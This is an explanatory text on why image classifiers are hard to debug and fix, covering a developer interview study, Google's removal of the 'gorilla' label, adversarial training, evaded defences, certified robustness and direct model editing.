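Enam's *Why is machine learning 'hard'?* says that it often takes tens of hours or days to learn whether a fix has worked. Enam argues that faults in an ordinary program can lie in the method or the code, while in machine learning they can also lie in the model or the data. If there are ten ways to go wrong in each, an ordinary program has 100 combinations and a machine-learning system has 10,000. Developers cope with the delay by running several experiments at once, but then they can't use the result of one to design the next.

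Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 people for about an hour each to learn how developers deal with failures in image models. All had worked for at least three years as data scientists, data engineers or software engineers, and they came from 17 organisations. Seven had a lot of experience with image models, seven had some, and four had built such models only a few times.

Each interviewee received the same imaginary task. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in, and an intern who has since left trained a ResNet on pictures from the web to recognise five kinds of room. The interviewees had to decide whether the company could use the model or whether it needed work first. They saw the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and some example pictures with the model's labels.

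The researchers had planted several problems. The training pictures were bright, professional photos of elegant rooms, while blind users would take snapshots at home. Televisions appeared only in the living rooms, and cats appeared in every picture of certain rooms. The living rooms that the model mistook for bedrooms all had a sofa that looked like a bed.

Most interviewees worked by trial and error. They changed the model or the data and checked whether accuracy improved, often without first stating a suspected cause. Only three tested a suspected cause in any other way. One of them suspected that the model associated white surfaces with kitchens, and said he would mask everything that wasn't white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" went up. Balayn and colleagues think such tests would probably take less time than retraining the model for every idea, but the interviewees found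 them difficult.

The most experienced people usually tried different architectures and settings first and looked closely at the content of the pictures last. One said that he tried different architectures "dumbly at the beginning", without being sure that the architecture was the problem. This order makes sense if a better setting is easy to find, but nobody could discover the television by trying different learning rates.

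Few of them looked for problems that the accuracy figures didn't show. Only two mentioned that the model might perform badly under ordinary changes such as poor light, although the task gave them good reason to worry about this. Of the 14 with at least some experience of image models, about three-quarters discussed searching for hidden failures only after the interviewer raised it. They also disagreed about when the model would be ready. One wanted more than 95% accuracy because blind people would depend on it, and others left the decision to the client.

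Apart from TensorBoard, a widely used program that plots the progress of training, almost none of them used the debugging tools that researchers have published. Many used saliency maps, sometimes to look for misleading clues and often just to explain a finished model to a client. None had learned a method for handling failures as part of a course.

The study had only eighteen participants, who discussed an imaginary model and had no code to run, so they may not represent the whole profession. Developers responsible for a real product may be more careful. But the researchers knew which faults they had planted, so the study shows that experienced developers can miss a fault that is visible in the pictures. Some of the trial and error therefore comes from habit and training. Developers with better habits would have caught the television, but probably not the pattern on the turtle's shell, which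 no one can recognise as a fault by looking at it.

### Taking the label away

Google released its Photos app, which sorted pictures by what they showed, in May 2015. Within a few months Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that it had filed pictures of him and a friend under "gorillas". Google apologised. Yonatan Zunger, then its chief social architect, said the company had also had problems with people of all races being labelled as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

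Google announced that it would stop applying the label "gorilla" and work on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. In the Communications of the ACM article, Anders Sandberg cited the case as an example of an industry that reacts quickly. Two years after the error became public, however, Google had only hidden it by blocking results, according to a later article in The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies.

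The New York Times checked again in May 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the images showed primates. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, but a search for "gorilla" did return a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, where the word was visible. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

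Google had the weights, the training data, the code and its own engineers, so lack of access wasn't the obstacle. The 2023 test doesn't prove that Google couldn't have built a better model, because the app would have shown no gorillas however good its model was. Photo recognition had improved greatly in those eight years, and the error had probably become much rarer. But Google would have needed to be confident that it would almost never happen. Even if the app made the mistake for only one photo in ten million, a billion photos of people would produce a hundred such insults. A developer who has retrained a network can only report how many mistakes turned up in a test, and can't be sure about every photo the way a programmer who has corrected the delivery rule can be sure about every order of 50 euros.

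Facebook also disabled a feature, the one that recommended topics, after its software asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". The company apologised (Michigan Public, *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*, 2021).

Removing a label hides one wrong answer but doesn't change the network. Some time after 2020, Nicolas Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, the company's image-labelling service for other businesses, on pictures of cartoon characters. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that darkening a character's skin was usually enough to make the service label the character an animal instead of a human. Google called the result unacceptable and said several teams were investigating. Kayser-Bril lists possible causes, such as too few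 Black people in the training photos or prejudiced labelling, but says nobody can tell which is responsible without an independent audit. The test used cartoons and a different service from Google Photos, so it doesn't show that the 2015 error had survived, but the two errors are closely related.

Changing a threshold is a milder fix of the same kind. In April 2020, Google Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". With a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label became "monocular". AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that the "gun" label was gone three days later. Google said that it had adjusted the confidence scores and found no evidence of a systematic bias related to skin tone. Agathe Balayn, then a doctoral student and later the first author of the interview study, tested several images and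 thought the error might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias.

With a higher threshold, the detector will also miss some real guns, the same trade-off Omnilert faced at Kenwood High School. A higher threshold offers little protection against an attacker, who can keep searching for an image that scores above it.

Blocking words is also easy to get around. In August 2026 a user complained that Google Photos returned nothing for "weed" or "cannabis" in their own pictures. Searching for "hemp" brought the pictures up, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). The block probably reflects rules about drugs rather than recognition errors, but it applies to the word someone types, not to what the model recognises.

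### A vulnerability with no vendor

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes notes about software vulnerabilities. A typical note names a product, lists the companies affected and gives the update to install. In March 2020, CERT/CC published a note about adversarial misclassification, which it described as "a vulnerability in the algorithm". That algorithm is gradient descent, so the note covers nearly every neural network.

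CERT/CC notified no vendors because its note doesn't concern any particular product. The note's severity score is 0, but the entries used to calculate it are blank, so the score doesn't mean that the problem is harmless. Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that it was unaware of a specific practical solution.

According to the note, an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it, using anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. One example is a 2019 demonstration in which stickers on a closed road made a Tesla change lanes. The formal definition refers to a change smaller than "some arbitrary" limit, which is too strong if it means any limit, however small. A network's scores change gradually as the pixels change, so a photo whose correct label scores clearly highest will keep that label under sufficiently tiny changes. At the sizes attackers normally use,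 however, the description fits every ordinarily trained network attacked in the earlier experiments.

CERT/CC recommends adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee protection. It also recommends treating the model like any other software that the surrounding system must protect, which leaves the fault in the model. A warehouse that counts boxes with a camera can have someone check the totals, but a car reading road signs at speed has far less time for such a check.

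### Faults that developers can find and fix

Many errors in image models have a cause that someone can locate, and the clearest cases are in the code around the network. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on pixel values between 0 and 1, but the app that uses it sends values between 0 and 255. Every input is then 255 times too large, and most of the labels are wrong. Ordinary debugging works here because the developer can find the line that prepares the photo, divide by 255 and restore the accuracy without retraining.

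Enam describes a fault that was harder to spot. While he was training a network, the loss kept falling and then jumping back up at regular intervals. After much trial and error, he found that the code wasn't shuffling the training examples properly, although the fault had looked like a problem with the data. A developer who has seen this pattern in the loss before can easily recognise it.

Faults in the data can also have a definite cause. A developer can look through the photos that a network gets wrong and correct any wrong labels. The television in the living rooms is a similar fault. Because a person can see a television, a developer who notices the pattern can add photos of living rooms without televisions and of other rooms with them, then test the network on each kind separately. The developer must still retrain the network, which may change its labels for other images, but knows what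 to add and what to test.

Software can also search for failures. Junfeng Yang of Columbia University and his colleagues built DeepXplore, a debugging tool that Scientific American described alongside the turtle. It tests a network on a wide range of confusing but realistic inputs and records which of the network's units, or neurons, have been active, much as testers of ordinary software check whether they have run every line of code. Yang said earlier tools couldn't show whether a test had reached every neuron. In tests on 15 networks, including some for self-driving cars and for detecting malware, DeepXplore found thousands of errors that earlier methods had missed.

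An automatic tester also needs a way to detect wrong answers, since nobody has labelled the new pictures. One possibility is to give the same picture to several networks trained for the same job. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong. Any two of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have flagged about 8,000 ImageNet photos for a person to check. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is a serious gap if they have learned the same misleading patterns from the same photos.

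The "bugs" that DeepXplore counted are what Balayn and colleagues call failures, inputs that produce a wrong answer. The tool finds and reproduces them far faster than a person could, but the remedy is to train the network on them. This training raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percent on average, and some networks reached 99%. Developers with a few thousand realistic failures to train on are better off than those with one misclassified turtle, but they still don't know which weights were at fault.

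## Does retraining or shielding the model solve the problem?

At every training step, adversarial training searches for images that fool the model, as an attacker would, and trains on them, instead of just adding one misread turtle to the training photos. It has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to almost 74%, more than any other repair, but it would probably not have prevented the model from misclassifying the turtle.

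### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over changes to the picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ and $y$ are a photo and its correct label, and $L$ is the loss. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that alter each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attacker solves the maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer solves the minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss were close to zero for every photo, no attack within $S$ could succeed.

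For each batch of CIFAR-10 photos, the training program does the following:

1. Move each photo to a random point within the budget.
2. Run the gradient search on the pixels for seven steps of 2/255 each, staying within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient for the weights on the altered photos, with their correct labels, and update the weights.

Then the search starts afresh on the next batch, because the weights have changed.

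For the two-patch turtle from the previous section, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the patches, the lowest score an attacker can reach is

$$1 - 0.1\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

Flipping the sign of a weight, as ordinary training did, does not change this number, so adversarial training can lower the worst loss only by shrinking the weights.

In the third step, the program updates the weights as if the altered photo were fixed, even though the worst-case alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the worst-case loss changes with the weights at the same rate as the loss on the worst-case photo held fixed. Networks aren't smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on evidence that the loss on altered photos fell steadily during training.

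They also checked whether the search gets near the true maximum loss. For a few images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient searches come close to the maximum, though they could all miss an isolated point with higher loss.

CIFAR-10 networks trained on image changes made in a single large step learned to handle that narrow kind of change but had no resistance to changes found by a many-step search. Training against the many-step search also failed for some small networks, which gave every picture the same label. A robust boundary between labels is more complicated than an ordinary one, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

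The best CIFAR-10 network in the paper was a ResNet with layers ten times wider than usual. It classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. RobustBench's leaderboard lists a network from the same paper at 44.04% under the stronger AutoAttack, so the one-step test overstated accuracy under attack by about 12 percentage points.

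Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With seven search steps, each photo needs eight gradient computations instead of one, so InceptionV3's 128 million would become about a billion. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the now usual ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, reduce the computation by 8 to 25% by starting with ordinary training and switching to adversarial training later. Rodriguez-Munoz, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, drops the search and instead penalises large pixel gradients on ordinary photos. On ImageNet this reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training, and used 60% as much computation.

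### From 0% to 74%

These are some of the milestones on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per value:

| Year | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Adversarial, with extra unlabelled photos | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Adversarial, larger network and extra photos | 91.10% | 65.87% |
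| 2023 | Adversarial, redesigned network and 50 million generated pictures | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Adversarial, 300 million generated pictures (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still held first place in April 2026. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photos, so the network's makers used an image generator to produce 6,000 more pictures for each real one. The network misreads 632 of the 10,000 test pictures without an attacker and 2,629 with one.

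The gains have slowed, from about 15 points between the 2018 and 2019 entries to about 14 over the next five years. They also look smaller on CIFAR-100, a harder task with pictures of the same size but 100 possible labels instead of ten. At the same budget, the best network on RobustBench for that task has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%.

For ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 76.52% of normal photos right and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, a ResNet-50 from 2020 got 64.02% of normal photos right and 34.96% under attack. Swin-L, a large vision transformer, had the highest robust accuracy on *RobustBench* in the summer of 2025, with 78.62% on normal photos and 59.68% under attack. It beats the ordinary ResNet-50 on normal photos only because it is a much stronger design.

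The leaderboard also has fewer independent successes than entries. Reznik and colleagues looked for independent networks among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries in February 2025 and had to drop seven, each of which was one of two particular networks, a smaller version of one, or an addition built on one.

### Would more computing finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how much further the same recipe could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated pictures as good as real ones, it is

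$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither reduces $E$.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. The previous record holder had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%.

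It is less encouraging about the future, forecasting that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The record network used a little over 10²¹, about a billion times less. The exact ceiling is very uncertain because the fit covers one family of networks on tiny pictures and the extrapolation is enormous. But even if the estimated number of operations were a thousand times too high, it would still be out of proportion for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

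Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling was 90% rather than 100% because some of the attacked pictures no longer showed what their labels claimed. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network and got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming people would also get the other 7,371 right, the average person's score is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid. In many of these, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39%, most of the people and the network gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different animal.

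The usual description of adversarial examples as changes that people don't notice fits ordinary networks, which can be fooled by changes that mean nothing to a person. A robust network is unaffected by most of those, so the attack has to use changes that resemble the target. On a tiny picture, the 8/255 limit leaves enough room for that.

The human score of 90.46% is approximate. The three people tested were on the research team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. An attack aimed at people might lower their score. Even so, the study helps separate the network's real failures from the benchmark's faults. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. That leaves 1,902 pictures, 19% of the whole test, that people could still recognise and the most robust network could not. In March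 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

### The price on ordinary photos

A robust network makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinary network, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile patterns predicts. Some of the drop in accuracy may also occur because the network has to learn a harder task without being any larger.

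Papers on robust networks usually report the robust network's ordinary accuracy but not that of the same design trained normally, so measuring the loss takes some care. *VanillaBench* provides this comparison for 186 robust networks. The last column below is an average that uses an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

| Test | Average ordinary accuracy of robust networks | Average loss against a matching ordinary network |
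|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, budget 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, budget 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.52 points |

For about half of the networks, nobody had published a figure for exactly the same design, so the comparison uses a similar one. If only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 13.96 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact. Only two robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

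On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, 8.52 points means about 4,260 extra mistakes. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The robust ImageNet networks average 46.69% under attack, and an ordinary network gets close to 0%. If all mistakes cost the same, robust training pays off once more than about 15% of the photos come from attackers:

$$\frac{8.52}{8.52 + 46.69} \approx 0.15$$

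Few photo apps face anything like that. A weapons detector might, in effect, because the few pictures someone has tampered with may be the ones that matter most. If mistakes on those pictures do more harm than other mistakes, the break-even share falls.

A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy on ordinary photos by mixing the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. MixedNUTS, an ImageNet leaderboard entry that does this, is correct on 81.48% of ordinary photos and 58.50% under attack. Compared with the most robust single network, it gains nearly three points of ordinary accuracy and loses about one point of robustness, but every photo must pass through both networks.

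### A budget that the attacker need not respect

Adversarial training protects against the set of changes $S$ that the developer wrote into the formula. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes slightly exceeded 0.3.

Adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling other types of change. The documentation for RobustBench includes a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example, and adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of damage, such as noise and blur. But Hendrycks and colleagues found no gain on their difficult natural photos, so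 a developer who trains against one kind of change can't assume that the network will cope better with another.

The changes to the turtle's texture far exceed the usual perturbation budget. An ImageNet network trained at 4/255 is trained on photos in which no pixel value moves by more than four steps out of 255. Painting a patch of shell a visibly different colour can easily move the values there by 40 steps or more. The training doesn't cover changes that large, although a robust network might happen to be harder to fool with paint as well. No result for the turtle's texture settles whether it is.

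A developer could instead define $S$ as a set of textures and use Expectation Over Transformation, the method that produced the turtle, for the inner search. This would take more computation, because every search step would average over several views. Training would also need 3D models of the objects, and ImageNet consists of flat photos. The developer would have to decide how much repainting to allow, and whatever the limit, an attacker could still use stickers, an odd pose or different lighting.

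On tiny images, letting an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 is too generous, because that is enough to turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another. The network is not at fault for changing its label in that case. For a real object, a limit on every pixel value is too strict, because it excludes many changes that would still leave people certain they were looking at a turtle.

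### Defences that hid the gradient

Retraining is slow, so many researchers have tried to shield the network instead. A filter might compress or blur the picture before the network receives it, to try to remove the attacker's pattern. A random step might resize or shift the picture differently each time, so that the attacker can't prepare for it. A detector might try to recognise and reject altered pictures. Many of these defences appeared to stop nearly every attack in the papers that introduced them.

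A filter can look strong while leaving the network vulnerable. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in and fails. But within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker could raise the pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which the filter rounds to 0.6. The network then receives a change of 0.1, about three times as large as the one the attacker made, so for this pixel the filter makes the weakness worse.

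Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker who knows the model's weights. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that didn't depend on them.

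When a filter has no useful gradient, the new attacks use the gradient of a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the filter barely changes the image, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the filter weren't there. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages over them, as the turtle's makers averaged over camera angles. The turtle is evidence against using random shifts and rotations as a defence, since its texture still fooled the classifier under all of them.

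Detectors fail for a related reason. A detector is usually another model that turns a picture into a score, so an attacker who knows the detector can search for a picture that fools both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detection methods in their 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

These failures taught researchers to test a defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. But in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen published defences whose makers had already tried adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the count isn't a failure rate for the whole field. The result does show that designers are poorly placed to find the weakest point of their own defence, because they have to imagine the best attack on something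 they have just built to resist attacks.

Some reported defenses cannot be as strong as claimed. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy on images of digits when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change values by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can recognize a digit in that. The attack used to test the model must have been too weak.

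RobustBench deals with this by accepting onto its leaderboard only networks that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time, and don't run a search of their own while labelling a picture. These rules exclude some defences that might be sound, but they allow a standard attack to measure robustness fairly well. Even so, four published defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%, although their ordinary accuracy is around 90%.

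### A record that didn't last

The rules don't catch every inflated score. MeanSparse, introduced in June 2024, is a step that developers can add to a network after adversarial training. When a feature inside the network is close to its average value, the step replaces it with the average, which removes small disturbances. MeanSparse seemed to set new robustness records, but its scores fell in a further evaluation that used a stand-in gradient of the kind Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described.

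| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, standard attack | With MeanSparse, after reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network of 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, best network of 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, best network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the reassessed figure is lower than the one for the network without MeanSparse, so the apparent improvement is gone. This doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, because the figures come from different attacks and the plain networks have no MeanSparse step for a special attack to exploit. Replacing small deviations with an average flattens the output in the same way as rounding pixels does, so the standard attack had less of a gradient to follow.

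*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still gives the old robust accuracy of 75.28% for the MeanSparse network, which it names as the most robust on CIFAR-10. The error makes little difference to the paper's main subject, the loss of ordinary accuracy, but it shows why readers need to check the date of any robustness record and the attack used to measure it.

Adversarial training has held up much better than shielding. Its scores, including the first CIFAR-10 network's, have dropped only a little as attacks improved. But all these scores only measure resistance to the attacks people have tried.

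### Guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the label, whatever search the attacker uses.

One way to obtain such a proof is to follow all the allowed pictures through the network at once. If each pixel may vary within a small range, one can compute lower and upper limits for each number in the first layer, then in the next, and so on up to the scores. If the lower limit for "turtle" is above the upper limit for every other label, no allowed picture can change the label. The ranges tend to grow much wider than necessary from layer to layer, so the method works best with small networks trained specially for it. RobustBench lists a five-layer network of this kind with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack leaves it at 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.4 percentage points above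 the proven figure. Its drawback is low accuracy on unaltered images, at 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing works with large networks too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard analysis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Instead of labelling a picture once, the program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, has the network label all of them and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the top label wins a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up a share $p_B$, then no change with a Euclidean distance below

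$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function from the two-spheres example, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, "turtle" wins 90% of the copies and "rifle" wins 10%. $\Phi^{-1}$ of 0.9 is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}$ of 0.1 is −1.28, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

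The proof works because noise blurs the difference between neighbouring pictures. If an attacker moves the picture a small distance, the noisy copies of the new picture overlap heavily with those of the old one, so the vote can't change much. A move of distance $d$ can lower the 1.28 for "turtle" by at most $d/\sigma$. Moving by 0.32 can lower it to 0.64, which still corresponds to 74% of the votes. Moving by 0.64 can lower it to 0, or 50%, and by the same reasoning "rifle" could have risen to 50%, so this is the smallest distance at which the result could change.

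This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works inside, and hidden gradients don't affect it because it doesn't rely on running an attack. But it covers only very small changes. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photo is 0.64 / 388, or 0.00165 per value. That is about 0.42 of one step out of 255, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. An attacker can make larger changes to fewer values, for example 16 steps to each of 100 values. But the usual limit for ImageNet attacks, 4/255 on every value, allows a distance of about 6.1, almost ten times the certified radius.

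More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it obscures the picture. Noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, and the network must learn to recognise objects through it. The number of votes also limits the radius. With 100,000 noisy copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote proves only that the true share is very probably above 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8 times the noise. Certifying a distance of 6.1 this way would require noise of 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white.

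On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test photos at a distance of 0.5. Certifying one photo with 100,000 noisy copies would take 500 trillion operations on a network like InceptionV3, which needs five billion per picture. Predicting the label without a certificate can take far fewer copies. The certificate also has a small chance of error, 0.1% per photo in their experiments, because the share of copies that receive each label is estimated from a sample.

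A repainted toy is far outside these distances. If new paint changed 30,000 of a photo's values by a tenth of the range each, the distance from the photo of the plain turtle would be about 17, compared with 0.64 in the example. The certificate for the plain turtle would still be true, but it wouldn't cover the painted one. The program could also certify the painted toy as a "rifle" if it classified most of the noisy copies of that photo that way, because the proof concerns whether the label stays the same, not whether it is right.

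## Can the trained network be edited directly?

In model editing, a developer deliberately changes chosen weights of a trained network to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Researchers have done this to image classifiers since at least 2021. Adversarial training, by contrast, recomputes every weight, and a filter in front of the network changes none. The claim that developers can adjust only data, features and parameters is therefore wrong if "parameters" means the settings, and misleading if it means the weights, because a developer can calculate a new weight for a stated purpose.

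### One police van in the snow

ImageNet has few photos of vehicles on snowy roads, and classifiers trained on it often misclassify such scenes. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) corrected many of these errors in VGG16, an ImageNet network, using a single example. They took a photo of a police van, marked the road by hand and pasted a snow texture over it, which gave them the same scene with and without snow.

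The researchers then chose one layer of the network. They recorded the numbers that enter it for the snowy road, called the key, and the numbers that leave it for the ordinary road, called the value. They changed the layer's weights so that the key produces the value. The later layers now receive the numbers for ordinary road where the picture shows snow. The technique came from work on image generators, where it could replace every dome in the generated pictures with a tree.

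On real photos of vehicles in snow, the edited network made fewer errors across several vehicle classes, not just police vans. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training from the existing weights, did not help when it used the same single example. The edit did little damage elsewhere. Of the 246 ImageNet test photos that contain snow, out of 50,000 in total, the network got three fewer right.

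In a second test, the team edited CLIP, which labels many household objects "iPod" when a paper note with that word is stuck to them. The edit used one photo of a teapot with such a note and a copy with the note whited out, and it fixed every error in the team's small test set. Fine-tuning also fixed many errors, but it tended to damage other behaviour, such as accuracy on real iPods.

A larger test used software to find objects such as wheels in existing photos and repaint them, for example as wood. With three examples from one class, editing often removed more than 20% of the errors that the repainting caused in other classes, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors there than it fixed. Many errors remained after editing.

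Someone still has to know which association is wrong. The repainting software can help find it. When it changed the grass in photos, VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same. But it only tests things that a person has thought of and that it can find in a photo.

### Where side effects come from

Suppose a layer computes only weighted sums, with weights $W$, so that it turns the key $k$ into $Wk$. The developer wants it to produce $v$ instead. The simplest change that does this is

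$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Here $v - Wk$ is the correction, and $k^\top k$ is the squared length of the key. Mathematicians call this a rank-one update, because every row of the added table is a multiple of $k$. Any other input $x$ also gets part of the correction:

$$W'x - Wx = \frac{k^\top x}{k^\top k}\,(v - Wk)$$

Suppose the layer has two inputs and two outputs and initially passes its input on unchanged. If $k = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 5)$, the correction is $(-3, 1)$ and $k^\top k$ is 25.

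| Input | Output before | Output after | Share of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 5) | 100% |
| (4, −3) | (4, −3) | (4, −3) | 0% |
| (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (1.12, 3.96) | 96% |

The input (4, −3) is at right angles to the key, so the edit doesn't affect it. The input (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction as the key and gets almost the whole correction, whether or not it needed one. In a real network, superposition makes features overlap, so an edit to one also affects the others.

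Santurkar and colleagues reduced the leak by steering the update away from directions that the layer's other inputs use. In the small example, a developer can protect (4, 3) by using a direction at right angles to it, $u = (3, -4)$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

The key still produces (0, 5), and the output for (4, 3) no longer changes. But $u^\top k$ is −7, so the output for (4, −3), which the first edit left unchanged, moves by about 3.4 times the correction in the opposite direction. In two dimensions, no edit can correct the key's output and leave both of the others unchanged.

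A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and its usual inputs may hardly use some of them. X-Edit, a method for medical images from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, allows changes only in those spare directions. It works out what they are from 500 training images that the network already classifies correctly. These are some of the results, next to those for fine-tuning and for retraining on all the data:

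| Task | Method | Errors fixed | Test accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | X-Edit | 14 of 14 | 0.36 |
| | Fine-tuning | 14 of 14 | 0.94 |
| | Retraining | 14 of 14 | 0.29 |
| Skin conditions | X-Edit | 92 of 93 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93 of 93 | 4.04 |
| | Retraining | 93 of 93 | 0.30 |
| Liver scarring, mildest stage against the rest | X-Edit | 8 of 8 | 4.25 |
| | Fine-tuning | 8 of 8 | 56.74 |
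| | Retraining | 4 of 8 | 1.42 |

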